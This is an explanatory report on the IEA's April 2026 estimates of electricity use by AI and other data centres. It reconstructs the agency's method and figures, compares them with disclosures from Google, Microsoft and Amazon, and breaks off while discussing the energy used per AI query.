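# The IEA's April 2026 findings on electricity use by AI data centres

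## What the IEA reported, and the terms needed to read it

A data centre is a site that houses servers, storage and network equipment, with the cooling and power supply they need. Email, banking and video streaming run in data centres. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also build their models there and run them for users. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres' electricity use worldwide has grown by around 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as total electricity use. The people who plan power stations and grids therefore want to know how much electricity data centres use now and will use in a few years.

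On 16 April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, published new global estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. The report's lead authors were Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh.

### The agency and its two reports

Seventeen industrialised countries founded the IEA in 1974, after an oil embargo had pushed prices to historic levels and exposed their dependence on imports. Its first task was oil security, and members agreed to respond together when supplies failed. According to the IEA's own history, they have done so several times, first during the Gulf War of 1991 and twice after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The agency's remit now covers every fuel, electricity, energy efficiency and climate policy. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of western Europe. The country lists that accompany the IEA's *The Stated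 Policies Scenario* (2026), a chapter of its latest annual outlook, also name six countries seeking membership and 14 associates, among them China and India.

Governments take the IEA's figures seriously partly because they help run the agency through its governing board, where the EU also takes part, as the European Commission notes. The IEA collects energy data from more than 180 countries, and its *World Energy Outlook*, published annually since 1998, is a common reference for energy planning. On AI, the agency worked with Canada and France during their presidencies of the G7 group of large economies, and supported the AI summits that France and India hosted.

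That standing rests mostly on fuels and power, for which official statistics are good. Data on data centres remain patchy, as Spencer and Singh acknowledge, and nobody has metered the world total, so the IEA estimates data centres' electricity use with a model of server shipments. The report gives the views of the IEA's secretariat, not necessarily those of its member governments. Outside reviewers of the drafts included staff of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, as well as grid companies and independent analysts. The technology companies know more than anyone about their own electricity use, but they also have a commercial interest in how policy makers see the subject.

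The April 2026 report is a follow-up to *Energy and AI*, the IEA's first report on the subject. According to the research institute IISD, the IEA started a programme on energy and AI in 2024, held a global conference that December and launched the first report on 10 April 2025. The IEA said that report was needed because policy makers and markets lacked the tools to judge what AI would mean for energy. Using a new global model, *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030.

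The second report keeps the framework of the first and updates the numbers. It then addresses eleven questions. Several had become pressing in the year between the reports, including whether developers gain anything by building their own gas-fired power plants and whether data centres raise other people's electricity bills.

### The main findings

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, while total electricity use grew by 3%. Use rose by 50% in AI-focused data centres, the IEA's term for sites with large numbers of servers that carry specialised AI chips. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly twice the 2025 figure and about 3% of world electricity demand. It expects use in AI-focused data centres to triple by then.

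Most of these numbers are in the IEA's executive summary. The IEA's press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, adds that the surge came "even with tightening bottlenecks", meaning that grid connections, electrical equipment and advanced chips all became harder to obtain.

The percentages can mislead because data centres' electricity use grew quickly from a small base. It rose by about 70 TWh in 2025, while world electricity use rose by roughly 830 TWh, based on the total of 28,600 TWh and the 3% growth rate in the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). Data centres therefore accounted for about a twelfth of the increase. Factories, air conditioners, electric vehicles and all other uses accounted for the rest.

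AI accounts for only part of the electricity that data centres use. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused sites to use around 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than three times the 2025 level. That implies a little under 155 TWh in 2025, or less than a third of the 485 TWh used by all data centres. By 2030 the share would be about half. "AI-focused" describes the equipment at a site, not every job that runs there. Many operators divide their floor space between AI hardware and ordinary servers, so the boundary is less clear than a single growth rate suggests.

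The 2030 figure is a rounded projection from the Base Case, the central one of four scenarios. The data tables behind it list 945 TWh, the same number as in the first report.

### Power and energy

Writing about data centres uses both gigawatts and terawatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount it uses over a period. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

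Spread over a year, 485 TWh is an average draw of about 55 GW. The IEA puts the installed capacity of the world's data centres, meaning the rated power of the equipment in place, at 114 GW in 2025. It calls the ratio of average draw to installed capacity the capacity factor, which it estimates at 48% for 2025.

When a company announces a "1 GW data centre", the figure may refer to installed capacity. If it does, and the site behaves like the world average, it will use about 4.2 TWh a year. Multiplying 1 GW by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 8.76 TWh, about twice as much. Announcements may also count capacity that the owner plans to fill only over several years.

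### Servers, chips and the work they do

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. Operators stack servers in racks, standard enclosures that take up less than a square metre of floor. A conventional server relies on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that suit most everyday computing. An accelerated server also has accelerators, chips built to make many calculations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Accelerators suit AI because AI models consist of very large arrays of numbers, and working with them means repeating simple arithmetic across the whole array.

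That work takes two forms, training and inference. In training, developers feed a model large volumes of data and adjust its internal numbers step by step until it performs the task they want. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot's model runs on a server to answer a question. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and grows as they use it more.

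The IEA sorts data centres into three types according to who runs them and for whom. The table gives its estimates for 2025. The last column is explained below.

| Type | Who runs it, and for whom | Electricity use, TWh | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | Major technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, at very large sites for cloud services, web hosting and increasingly AI | 200 | 1.13 |
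| Colocation and service provider | Firms that lease space to customers for their own equipment, or supply both the space and the equipment | 170 | 1.49 |
| Enterprise | Businesses and institutions, for their own use, typically at smaller and less efficient sites | 115 | 1.89 |

The label "AI-focused" describes the servers inside a data centre and is separate from the three types, so a site can be AI-focused whether a technology giant runs it for its own use or a smaller firm rents it out.

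Traditional data centres draw between 10 and 25 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), while a hyperscale AI centre can draw more than 100 MW, according to the IEA's web page *Artificial intelligence*. The IEA compares the annual electricity use of a 100 MW centre with that of 100,000 households. The largest centre under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, measures how much electricity a site needs on top of its computing. It is the site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone:

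PUE = total electricity use ÷ electricity use of computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean that all of a site's electricity went to servers, storage and networking. In 2025 the world's data centres used 485 TWh, of which computing equipment used 352 TWh, for an average PUE of 1.38. The other 133 TWh was overhead, mostly cooling and losses in power equipment. If an operator cuts a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 and the computing equipment uses the same amount of electricity, the overhead falls by two-thirds and the site's total use by a quarter.

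PUE is a fair guide to the efficiency of a site's cooling and power supply but a poor guide to the efficiency of AI, because it does not measure how well the servers use their electricity. Suppose a site's computing takes 100 units of electricity and its overhead takes 20, for a PUE of 1.2. If the owner installs better servers that do the same work with 50 units, and the overhead falls only to 15, the PUE worsens to 1.3 even though the site's total use has fallen from 120 units to 65.

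### A small share of the world, a large share of some regions

Spencer and Singh put data centres' share of world electricity in 2025 at 1.5% in their chapter on location and 1.7% in their chapter on financial markets. The 1.7% figure fits the totals better, since 485 TWh is 1.7% of 28,600 TWh. The 1.5% figure matches the share that the IEA had published for 2024 and may have been carried over from there.

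Data centre electricity use is also very uneven geographically. The United States accounted for 224 TWh of the 2025 total, China for 117 TWh and Europe for 72 TWh, which leaves about 15% for the rest of the world. Data centres also cluster within these places, and they use as much as 20 to 30% of all electricity in some of the states, metropolitan areas and regions where they are concentrated.

The IEA defines a cluster as a group of data centres within a 100 km radius that together have at least 500 MW of designed capacity. About 60% of the world's data-centre capacity is in such clusters. Operators choose these areas because they already have customers, fibre-optic networks, power lines and skilled workers, and often because of tax incentives. The largest cluster is in Northern Virginia. The main European ones are around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin.

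AI has so far loosened this pattern only a little, although a company can train a model far from the people who will use it. The IEA examined 21 very large AI-focused sites in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW, and found 19 of them within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. Once complete, many of the largest AI sites will draw far more power than the cities beside them. Around 65% of the capacity under construction worldwide is in existing clusters, and part of the remainder will form new ones. In Virginia, almost every planned project is inside or next to the established cluster, while in Texas most of the new capacity will go into new clusters, many of them near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin. If developers built everything they have announced, the clustered share of world capacity would rise above 70%.

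## How the IEA arrives at 485 TWh and the 50% rise

Electricity suppliers meter their large customers, but national energy statistics usually count data centres together with offices, shops and other commercial buildings. Data published by data centre owners are also incomplete. Company reports from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta support an estimate of 110 TWh for 2024, about a quarter of the world total, and no such data for 2025 existed when the IEA did its work. The IEA therefore estimates the total from the number of servers in use, the power each one draws and the extra electricity the buildings need.

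Spencer and Singh explain the method in an annex to the April 2026 report. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, developed the method over the past two decades.

### From shipments to electricity

The IEA starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. Servers last several years, so the stock in use in 2025 includes machines shipped in earlier years. In the simplest case, where every server lasts five years, the 2025 stock is the sum of shipments from 2021 to 2025.

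The assumed lifetime has less effect on the count of AI servers than on the count of ordinary ones. When shipments are the same every year, raising the lifetime from five years to six adds 20% to the count. When shipments grow by 50% a year, the same change adds only 5%, because the extra year of shipments it includes is the oldest and therefore the smallest.

The next step is the average power of a server:

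average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Maximum power is the most a server draws in operation, which differs from the manufacturer's rating, especially for accelerated servers. Idle power is what a server draws while doing no useful work. Utilisation is the share of its computing capacity in use.

A hypothetical AI server draws 8 kilowatts (kW) at its busiest and 2 kW when idle. At 50% utilisation, its average power is (8 − 2) × 0.5 + 2 = 5 kW. A fleet of 100,000 such servers, running for all 8,760 hours of a year, would use 4.4 TWh. Because the servers draw power even when idle, electricity use rises more slowly than the work done. At 60% utilisation, the fleet would do 20% more work and use 12% more electricity.

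The IEA uses simpler methods for storage and network equipment. It estimates the stock of storage drives from shipments of hard disks and an assumed split between hard disks and solid-state drives, and keeps their utilisation constant. It estimates network equipment from the number of network ports on the servers, and assumes this equipment runs at full utilisation all year. For the fast networks that link accelerators, it bases the number on accelerated servers alone.

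These shortcuts probably have little effect on the total. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its 2025 report, servers account for around 60% of electricity use in modern data centres, storage for around 5% and network equipment for up to 5%. The model covers network equipment inside data centres, but not the phone masts and cables that carry data to users.

The last step adds cooling, power supply equipment and lighting. For each region and each type of data centre, the IEA multiplies the electricity use of the computing equipment by a PUE value:

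electricity use of a region = sum over the three types of (servers + storage + network) × PUE

The estimate depends heavily on the type of data centre assumed. The hypothetical fleet and its building would use 4.9 TWh a year at the average PUE for a hyperscale centre, 1.13, and 8.3 TWh at the enterprise average, 1.89.

### Where the inputs come from

The shipment figures come mainly from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. IDC's series covers 2019 to 2028 and dates from 2024, so its 2025 figure was a forecast. The IEA compares it with newer data from Omdia, another research firm, and from SemiAnalysis, which specialises in the chip industry. It also draws on work by the Borderstep Institute in Germany and on many earlier studies.

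The IEA relies heavily on US data for how servers behave. It takes their lifetime, power draw, idle power and utilisation from a 2024 study of US data centres by Arman Shehabi and colleagues, and applies those values to the rest of the world. It also uses a public database of test results for the idle power of conventional servers. The split between types of storage drive comes from another US estimate.

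This assumption is the most open to doubt. By the IEA's figures, 54% of data centres' electricity use in 2025 was outside the United States. If Chinese companies keep their servers longer than American companies do, or leave more of them idle, the world total is wrong, and better shipment data would not correct it.

PUE values vary by region as well as by type. The IEA bases them on a 2022 study by Lei and Masanet, and uses improvements that companies such as Google have reported to estimate how PUE changes over time. It assumes that data centres of the same type differ between regions only in how much cooling they need. Its regional averages for 2025 range from 1.30 in the United States to 1.88 in the Middle East, with China at 1.47. Part of that spread reflects the mix of types, since hyperscale centres lower a region's average.

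The regional figures are less reliable than the world total because the IEA first estimates the world's stock of equipment and then divides it among regions, mostly following IDC's regional breakdown. For finer detail it uses data centre revenues, databases of projects and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption, which is at best an indirect guide to how many AI servers a country had in 2025.

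The reviewers Spencer and Singh list include Jonathan Koomey, Jens Malmodin and Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute. All three helped to build the field, and the model draws on their studies. They were well placed to catch mistakes in the calculation but less likely to question the approach itself.

### Checking the 2025 total

Readers can reproduce the total from the published tables. One route multiplies the electricity use of computing equipment by the average PUE:

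352 TWh × 1.38 = 486 TWh

The difference of 1 TWh from the published figure is rounding. Working type by type removes it:

- hyperscale: 177 TWh × 1.13 = 200 TWh
- colocation and service provider: 114 TWh × 1.49 = 170 TWh
- enterprise: 61 TWh × 1.89 = 115 TWh

The other route multiplies installed capacity by the hours in a year and the capacity factor:

114 GW × 8,760 hours × 48% = 479 TWh

This is about 1% too low, again because of rounding. A capacity factor of 48.5% would give 484 TWh.

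The agreement shows that the tables are consistent, but the second calculation is not independent evidence for the total. Total capacity in the tables is very close to the computing equipment's capacity multiplied by PUE (82 GW × 1.38 = 113 GW), so both calculations appear to use the same server count and PUE values.

The second calculation shows more clearly how much the total depends on utilisation. Each percentage point of capacity factor adds 10 TWh, so data centres would have used about 450 TWh in 2025 if the true average were 45%, and about 520 TWh if it were 52%. An error of 0.05 in the world average PUE would change the total by about 18 TWh.

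The IEA's tables give a single value for 2025 without an error range. In 2025 the IEA wrote of "substantial uncertainty" about data centres' current and future electricity use. Spencer and Singh sound more confident, and call the projections of data centre demand the best-supported of the IEA's estimates of how AI affects energy. But the other estimates, of how much energy AI could save and how much extra demand it could create through economic growth, are far more speculative.

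The same report also rounds its 2025 estimates of 17% growth and a 485 TWh total. One chapter gives "more than 15%" and "almost 500 TWh", and another gives "around 500 TWh today". Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, also used the round number, reporting the IEA's latest projection of about 1,000 TWh in 2030 as double the current level.

### Where the growth came from

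Electricity use was 416 TWh in 2024 according to the tables, so it rose by 69 TWh in 2025. The table below divides this increase by region and then by type of data centre. The row for the rest of the world shows the total increase minus that of the three named regions.

| | 2024, TWh | 2025, TWh | Increase, TWh | Growth | Share of world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 416 | 485 | 69 | 17% | 100% |
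| United States | 183 | 224 | 41 | 22% | 59% |
| China | 102 | 117 | 15 | 15% | 22% |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Rest of the world | 63 | 72 | 9 | 14% | 13% |
| Hyperscale | 166 | 200 | 34 | 20% | 49% |
| Colocation and service provider | 144 | 170 | 26 | 18% | 38% |
| Enterprise | 106 | 115 | 9 | 8% | 13% |

The United States accounted for well over half of the increase, and its data centres grew faster than those of any other major region. Europe used about 15% of the total but accounted for a disproportionately small share of the increase. Most of the growth in the rest of the world was in Asia outside China. Africa, the Middle East and Central and South America together used less than 5 TWh in 2025, about 1% of the world total.

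Hyperscale centres, which the technology giants own, contributed half of the increase. Colocation firms and service providers contributed nearly as much, but many of their customers are also large technology companies, so those companies account for some of that growth too.

Nearly all of the growth came from extra equipment. Installed capacity rose from 97 GW to 114 GW, while the capacity factor fell from 49% to 48%. This pattern is partly due to the method, because the IEA has good information on equipment shipments and much less on how intensively owners use the equipment. If AI companies used their chips more intensively in 2025 than the US estimates imply, the true increase was larger.

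Computing equipment accounted for 57 TWh of the increase, and cooling and other overhead for 12 TWh. Overhead grew more slowly because PUE improved in all three types. At 2024 PUE values, data centres worldwide would have used about 8 TWh more in 2025. The IEA infers this saving from a small number of company reports, so the estimate is less certain than the one for growth in computing equipment's electricity use.

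A growth rate can be more reliable than the totals behind it. If the IEA's utilisation figures are 5% too high in both years, the error cancels when one year is divided by the other. But an error in only one year, such as one caused by a wrong forecast of 2025 shipments, changes the growth rate. If the 2024 total is right and the 2025 total is off by up to 2% in either direction, the true growth rate is between 14% and 19%.

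### The level behind the 50% rise

Spencer and Singh set no minimum number of accelerators for a data centre to count as AI-focused. The annex uses only the three types in the table above and does not explain how the IEA divides servers between AI-focused sites and others. Outsiders can therefore check the 17% using published numbers, but not the 50%.

The IEA also does not state how much electricity AI-focused data centres used in 2025. A chart in the report plots the amount without printing a value. The accompanying data file covers installed capacity, PUE, load factor and electricity use, but Spencer and Singh list no separate series for AI-focused centres in their description of the file.

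A threefold rise to 465 TWh in 2030 implies 155 TWh in 2025, and the 50% rise in 2025 then puts 2024 at 103 TWh. The report's summary describes use as "tripling", but the chapter behind it gives the increase as "more than threefold", which would make both numbers lower. A factor of 3.3, for example, would give 141 TWh and 94 TWh. About 150 TWh in 2025 and 100 TWh in 2024 are reasonable estimates. These figures are inferred from rounded numbers, and the IEA has not published them.

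On that reading, electricity use by AI-focused centres rose by about 50 TWh in 2025, which was between two-thirds and three-quarters of the growth across all data centres. Use in the remaining centres rose by only about 6%, though that was still twice as fast as total electricity use worldwide.

The reconstruction also suggests that some of the AI growth happened outside hyperscale centres. Electricity use rose by 34 TWh across all hyperscale centres, but by about 50 TWh at AI-focused sites. Unless use fell at ordinary hyperscale centres, some of the AI growth must have been in buildings that other firms run, such as newer cloud companies that rent out AI computing.

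The IEA later raised its projection for electricity use by all data centres in 2030, from 950 TWh in April to roughly 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The reconstruction takes both the 2030 level and the growth factor from the April projection, so the revision does not affect it unless the IEA also changes its estimate for 2025.

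### What the 50% measures

The IEA estimated a 50% rise in the electricity use of a class of data centres, including their ordinary servers, storage drives, network equipment and cooling. This is often shortened to "AI's electricity use rose by 50%", which is a reasonable but slightly inexact headline.

In its 2025 report, the IEA expected accelerated servers to account for almost half of the growth in data centres' electricity use between 2024 and 2030. In the reconstruction above, AI-focused centres account for about 70% of the growth over the same period. The two projections come from different editions but have the same total for 2030, so most of the gap is probably electricity used by the other equipment and the cooling at AI-focused sites.

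There are also errors in the other direction, because the IEA counts some of the electricity used for AI under conventional centres. A bank that runs a fraud-detection model on a few accelerators in its own data centre is using AI, but its site would hardly qualify as AI-focused. Small models can also run on CPUs. Conversely, some accelerators do scientific computing unrelated to AI, and the IEA cannot tell from a shipment record what a chip's owner will use it for.

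Existing data centres can also be reclassified. If a company fills half of one with accelerators and the site then counts as AI-focused, its entire electricity use would move into the faster-growing class, including the use that predates the accelerators. Such conversions could make the 50% somewhat higher than the growth in AI's own electricity use. The IEA does not report how it treats them.

The 50% rise also does not measure how much AI use grew. There are no comprehensive statistics on that, but the IEA notes that major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue. Electricity use can grow much more slowly than users or revenue because the energy needed for a given task has fallen quickly.

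Satellite data provide the best outside support for rapid growth. The IEA uses them to track the construction of "AI factories", its term for advanced data centres designed specifically for AI, and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. That is equivalent to doubling every year, well above the 50% rise in electricity use by AI-focused centres. The two rates can differ because AI factories are the newest part of the AI-focused class, and operators install servers in a new building gradually, so electricity use lags behind capacity. The satellite data make it hard to believe that AI-focused centres grew only slowly in 2025, but they cannot show whether electricity use rose by 40%, 50% or 60%.

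The model cannot establish the exact size of the rise either. If the IEA's 2024 estimate for AI-focused centres were correct but its 2025 estimate were 5% too high or too low, the true rise would be about 43% or 58%, respectively.

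## How 2025 compared with earlier projections and other estimates

Spencer and Singh write that the 17% growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025 was "in line with IEA projections". They mean the April 2025 projections, in which use rose from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. Readers can also compare the 2025 estimate with figures that some of the largest technology companies published after the IEA finished its work.

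### The April 2025 projection

The IEA put average growth from 2024 to 2030 at around 15% a year, but the text of its 2025 chapter on AI's energy demand gives no number for 2025 itself. If use grew by the same percentage every year, it would have reached 476 TWh in 2025:

415 TWh × (945 ÷ 415)^(1/6) = 476 TWh

The IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 is 9 TWh, or about 2%, higher than the steady path. The gap in growth is proportionally larger, since data centres added 69 TWh in 2025 and would have added 61 TWh on the steady path.

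If electricity use had risen by the same number of terawatt-hours every year, it would have reached 503 TWh in 2025. The estimate of 485 TWh is 18 TWh below that figure and 9 TWh above the one that assumes a constant percentage growth rate, so "in line" is a fair description.

The test is also easy to pass without knowing anything about AI. The IEA's tables show use rising just under 16%, from 360 TWh in 2023 to 416 TWh in 2024. Assuming the same percentage growth again would have given a prediction of 481 TWh for 2025, which is closer to the estimate than the steady path is.

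The regional figures fit less well. The next table assumes that each region follows a steady path to the increase the IEA projected in 2025 for 2024 to 2030. The row for the rest of the world is the world total minus the three named regions.

| | Projected increase, 2024 to 2030, TWh | Steady path for 2025, TWh | IEA estimate for 2025, TWh | Difference, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 240 | 210 | 224 | +14 |
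| China | 175 | 120 | 117 | −3 |
| Europe | 45 | 74 | 72 | −2 |
| Rest of the world | 70 | 71 | 72 | +1 |
| World | 530 | 476 | 485 | +9 |

The United States accounts for all of the excess. Its data centres used 22% more electricity than in 2024, compared with the 15% increase that the forecast implied if growth was steady. Growth in China and Europe was slightly lower than the forecast implied. The world total was therefore a poor guide to the forecast's accuracy for grid planners in Virginia or Texas.

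Electricity use by AI-focused data centres also grew faster than the IEA's earlier projection implied. In April 2025 the IEA expected it to more than quadruple by 2030, which is about 26% a year if growth were steady. Estimated growth in 2025 was 50%. From the roughly 103 TWh inferred above for 2024, 26% growth would have given 130 TWh in 2025, while 50% growth gives 155 TWh. The difference of about 25 TWh is nearly three times the difference for all data centres.

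Slower growth elsewhere probably offset much of this, which helps explain why the total came out close to the projection. The IEA had expected the electricity use of conventional servers to grow by 9% a year, but use at sites that are not AI-focused rose by only about 6% in 2025, although the two categories do not match exactly.

Assuming steady growth gives a particularly weak benchmark for the AI figures. The IEA's latest projection has electricity use at AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, compared with the 50% jump in 2025. If the agency already expected faster growth in the early years when it wrote the 2025 report, the 50% may not have surprised it.

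The larger problem is that the projection and the estimate of actual use come from the same model and rest mainly on the same 2024 forecast of server shipments. Their close match therefore mostly means that the agency saw little reason to change its inputs. If the assumptions about how heavily servers are used are wrong, both figures will be wrong but will still agree.

Other research groups' estimates are not fully independent of the IEA's, because the IEA based its model partly on work by several of those groups. Electricity bills and meter readings, held by the companies that own the servers, are a better check.

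### What Google and Microsoft reported

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023. Google and Microsoft have since published another year of data.

Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, up 38.4%, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), which draws on the company's environmental report. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that the company's total electricity use rose by 11.8 TWh and that data centres account for more than 97% of the total. Growth in Google's electricity demand sped up from 27% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

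Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that the whole company used 37.0 TWh, up 24% from 29.8 TWh. The Google levels in the table below are calculated from the reported increase and growth rate.

| | Previous year, TWh | Latest year, TWh | Increase, TWh | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, data centres, calendar 2025 | 30.7 | 42.5 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Microsoft, whole company, year to June 2025 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 7.2 | 24% |
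| Both | 60.5 | 79.5 | 19.0 | 31% |

The two companies' electricity use grew almost twice as fast as the IEA's estimate for all data centres, and about 1.5 times as fast as its estimate of 20% for hyperscale centres. Whether this suggests that the IEA's figures are too low depends on what the companies count.

Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so its latest figure covers the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. If its electricity use kept growing at 24% a year, the total for calendar 2025 would be about 41 TWh. Microsoft's reported figure also includes offices and other buildings.

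Leased space is a bigger complication. S&P Global (2026) calculated from Microsoft's data that data centres the company owns and controls accounted for only about 43% of its electricity use, or 16 TWh. Microsoft is also leasing more capacity from other firms. The IEA would count a hall that Microsoft rents as colocation, although the servers inside belong to one of the world's largest technology companies.

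According to the notes attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet's 2025 figures, Google's purchased electricity covers everything at the data centres it owns and operates, but only its own computing equipment at leased ones. Alphabet accounts separately for emissions from the landlord's cooling and other overhead. The IEA includes that overhead in its total, so 42.5 TWh slightly understates Google's share of world use.

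Both companies' figures are much more reliable than a model estimate. Alphabet uses invoices, utility bills and meter readings where it has them, and estimates the rest from floor area. Ernst & Young found nothing that needed material correction, though its review was much less thorough than a full audit. The total it reviewed for Alphabet, 44.0 TWh of energy including fuels, is consistent with the 43.6 TWh reported for electricity, leaving about 0.4 TWh for everything else.

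Microsoft's data also offer some support for the regional pattern. The company reports its emissions from purchased electricity, calculated from the average mix of each local grid, and these change roughly in line with its electricity use. They rose by 22% in North America and by 13% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The IEA's growth figures are 22% for the United States and 6% for Europe. The American figures match partly by chance, because grids also change from year to year, but both sources show faster growth on the American side.

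### Amazon's missing total

Amazon may be the largest electricity user of the four. It wrote in its 2025 sustainability report that it added more data centre capacity that year than any other company, including more than 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter. The report's main tables cover emissions and renewable energy projects but give no total for electricity use. The IEA also lacked a total for 2024 and inferred Amazon's use from its water consumption.

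Repeating that approach for 2025 gives a strange result. Amazon's data centres drew 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, down from 0.15 in 2024, as Quartz (2026) reported. They used about 2.5 billion US gallons of water in all, or 9.5 billion litres:

9.5 billion litres ÷ 0.12 litres per kWh = 79 billion kWh, or 79 TWh

Rounding in the two inputs alone puts the answer anywhere between about 74 and 84 TWh.

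Even the bottom of that range is hard to reconcile with the IEA's 2024 figure. Subtracting Google's and Microsoft's use from the 110 TWh leaves about 50 TWh for Amazon and Meta together. Amazon's use would have had to rise by half in one year even if Meta had used no electricity.

Capacity data also suggest a lower number. Amazon operated more than 7.2 GW of self-built computing capacity in early 2026, according to S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026). At Amazon's reported PUE of 1.14, these sites would use about 72 TWh a year if every server ran continuously at full power. At 52%, the IEA's average capacity factor for hyperscale centres, they would use about 37 TWh a year. The figure for 2025 would be somewhat lower because some of the equipment was not yet in place.

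Leased data centres would add to the 37 TWh, but they would have to use more electricity than Amazon's own sites to bring the total to 79 TWh. A simpler explanation is that the water total and the water ratio cover different sets of sites. Either way, a method that can be wrong by a factor of two is a weak basis for one of the four largest numbers in the IEA's company total.

The growth rate is also uncertain. New Energy World's *Big tech counts the energy costs of AI* (2026) cites Amazon's report for a 35% rise in electricity demand in 2025, but this may be a misreading. Amazon reports a 34% rise in *emissions* from purchased electricity, and both sources attribute the rise they describe to data centres, electric delivery vehicles and the electrification of buildings.

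Emissions of this kind are a poor guide to electricity use, because Amazon adjusts them for the clean power it has contracted to buy. They fell by almost half between 2019 and 2024, even though the company was expanding rapidly. Microsoft's emissions on the same basis rose about tenfold in its latest financial year, while its electricity use rose by 24%.

### Fitting the companies into the world total

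Google and Microsoft together accounted for about 16% of data centres' electricity use in 2025 and more than a quarter of the year's increase. If the IEA's estimates are right, electricity use by all other data centres combined grew by about 14%. That is plausible, so the two companies' figures are consistent with the IEA's estimate of 17% growth across all data centres.

A rough calculation for all four companies raises more doubt. If electricity use at Amazon and Meta grew by 31%, the combined rate for Google and Microsoft, the four would have used about 144 TWh in 2025, an increase of 34 TWh. The IEA estimates the same increase for all hyperscale centres, including those of Chinese companies and other American ones, which were also growing.

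In 2024, too, the four companies' use and the IEA's figure for all hyperscale centres each rose by about 18 TWh. Leasing probably explains most of this, since use at colocation and service provider sites rose by 32 TWh in 2024 and 26 TWh in 2025. The split between hyperscale and colocation is therefore a poor measure of how much of the growth the technology giants caused.

The world total avoids this problem because it includes both types. If the four's use grew by 31% in 2025, everyone else's would have risen by 11%, down from 14% in 2024. Such a slowdown is possible because smaller buyers struggled to get chips and grid connections, but newer cloud companies were expanding quickly. If everyone else's use had kept growing at 14%, the world total would have been about 493 TWh, an increase of between 18% and 19%.

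That is only 8 TWh above the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh, and it depends on assumed growth for two of the four companies. Still, it suggests that the IEA's estimate is more likely to be slightly low than slightly high, at least judging by the largest companies' growth.

Evidence on cooling and other overhead, by contrast, suggests that the IEA's figure for enterprise centres may be too high. Amazon's PUE of 1.14 is almost identical to the IEA's average of 1.13 for hyperscale centres. But Amazon cites an average of 1.63 for data centres that businesses run on their own premises, well below the IEA's 1.89 for enterprise centres. Amazon sells cloud services to these businesses and has an incentive to make their data centres look inefficient, so it is unlikely to have chosen a figure that is too low.

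If enterprise centres use 1.63 times as much electricity as their computing equipment alone, the equipment's 61 TWh implies a total of 99 TWh for those centres, rather than 115 TWh. The world total would fall by 16 TWh, to 469 TWh. A similar correction would apply to 2024, so growth in 2025 would still be about 17%.

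## Energy per AI task: falling for each query, rising with harder tasks

Server shipments and company accounts show how much electricity data centres use, but not which tasks use it. Forecasting AI's demand also requires knowing how much energy it takes to answer a question, generate a video clip or complete a coding job. A short text answer takes about a third of a watt-hour (Wh), as much as a 100-watt television uses in 12 seconds. A coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps on its own, can use several hundred times as much on one job.

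### The 2025 figures for a single query

Google has published the most thorough measurement. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run the company's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, idle machines held in reserve 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. The figure does not cover images or video, and it excludes the energy used by training, networks outside the data centre and the user's device.

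If the team had counted only the accelerators in Google's most efficient data centres, the result would have been 0.10 Wh. Much of the disagreement between published figures arises because researchers count different things.

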